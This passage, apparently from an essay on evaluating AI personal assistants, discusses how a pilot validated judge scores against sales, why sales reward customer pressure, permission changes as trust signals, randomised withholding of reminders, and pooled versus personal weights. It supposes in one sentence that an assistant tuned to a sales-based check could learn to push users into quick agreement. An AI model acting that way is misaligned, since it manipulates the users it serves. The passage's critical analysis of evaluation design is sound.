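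A check like this can be badly misleading if it mixes different kinds of assistant, as the pilot did. The pilot covered 14 conversations, some by human consultants and some by an AI agent, and those without a sale had the higher average score. Humans made all three sales, while the AI agent scored well on memory and sold nothing. The reversal disappeared in the larger study, which included only human consultants.

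Chen and colleagues treat the judge's scores as broadly accurate and the choice of criteria as the problem. A benchmark for assistants could have the same problem even if its judge agrees perfectly with human raters, because the judge and the raters could all be using a list of criteria that includes things that don't benefit users.

### Why sales are a poor model for assistants

A payment is the seller's goal, but the buyer may regret it. Chen and colleagues examined 30 conversations that had ended in a sale and found trust problems after the purchase in half of them and mentions of refunds in 43%. All the human consultants created a sense of urgency near the end, and some customers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night. If pressure produces payments, a check against sales will favour pressure. An assistant tuned in this way could learn to get quick agreement to every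 proposal.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Parents who already intended to pay may have made the consultant's pacing look good because they seldom refused, so the consultant had few refusals to ignore. If so, improving the pacing score might not increase sales. Chen and colleagues say that only a randomised comparison could settle this.

Personal assistants have no single result as clear as a payment, since a week of help might include a booking, three reminders, a draft and several decisions to stay silent. The closest thing to a recorded judgement of that help may be how users change the assistant's permissions. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an assistant edit test code freely, then starts to require review after repeated errors. That change is a sign of lost trust that the user gives without extra effort. But this sign may be missing for users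 who are too cautious to have given permission or too careless to withdraw it.

Evaluators also need to compare results with what would have happened without the assistant's help. A user who catches the train after a reminder might have caught it anyway. An assistant could withhold some low-stakes reminders at random and compare the results, as a health app can do with suggestions to go for a walk. This would also measure what happens when the assistant says nothing, which can't be measured from sales records. Withholding reminders about medicines or bills would be hard to justify.

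Even a good measure of results would have to be pooled over many people to produce a reliable correlation, which works against personalisation. Chen and colleagues' scheme gives pacing the same 40% weight for every parent. If most users benefit from early reminders, pooled weights will favour early reminders even for the minority who find them stressful. Learning separate weights for one person would take many recorded results from that person, and their preferences might change before there were enough.
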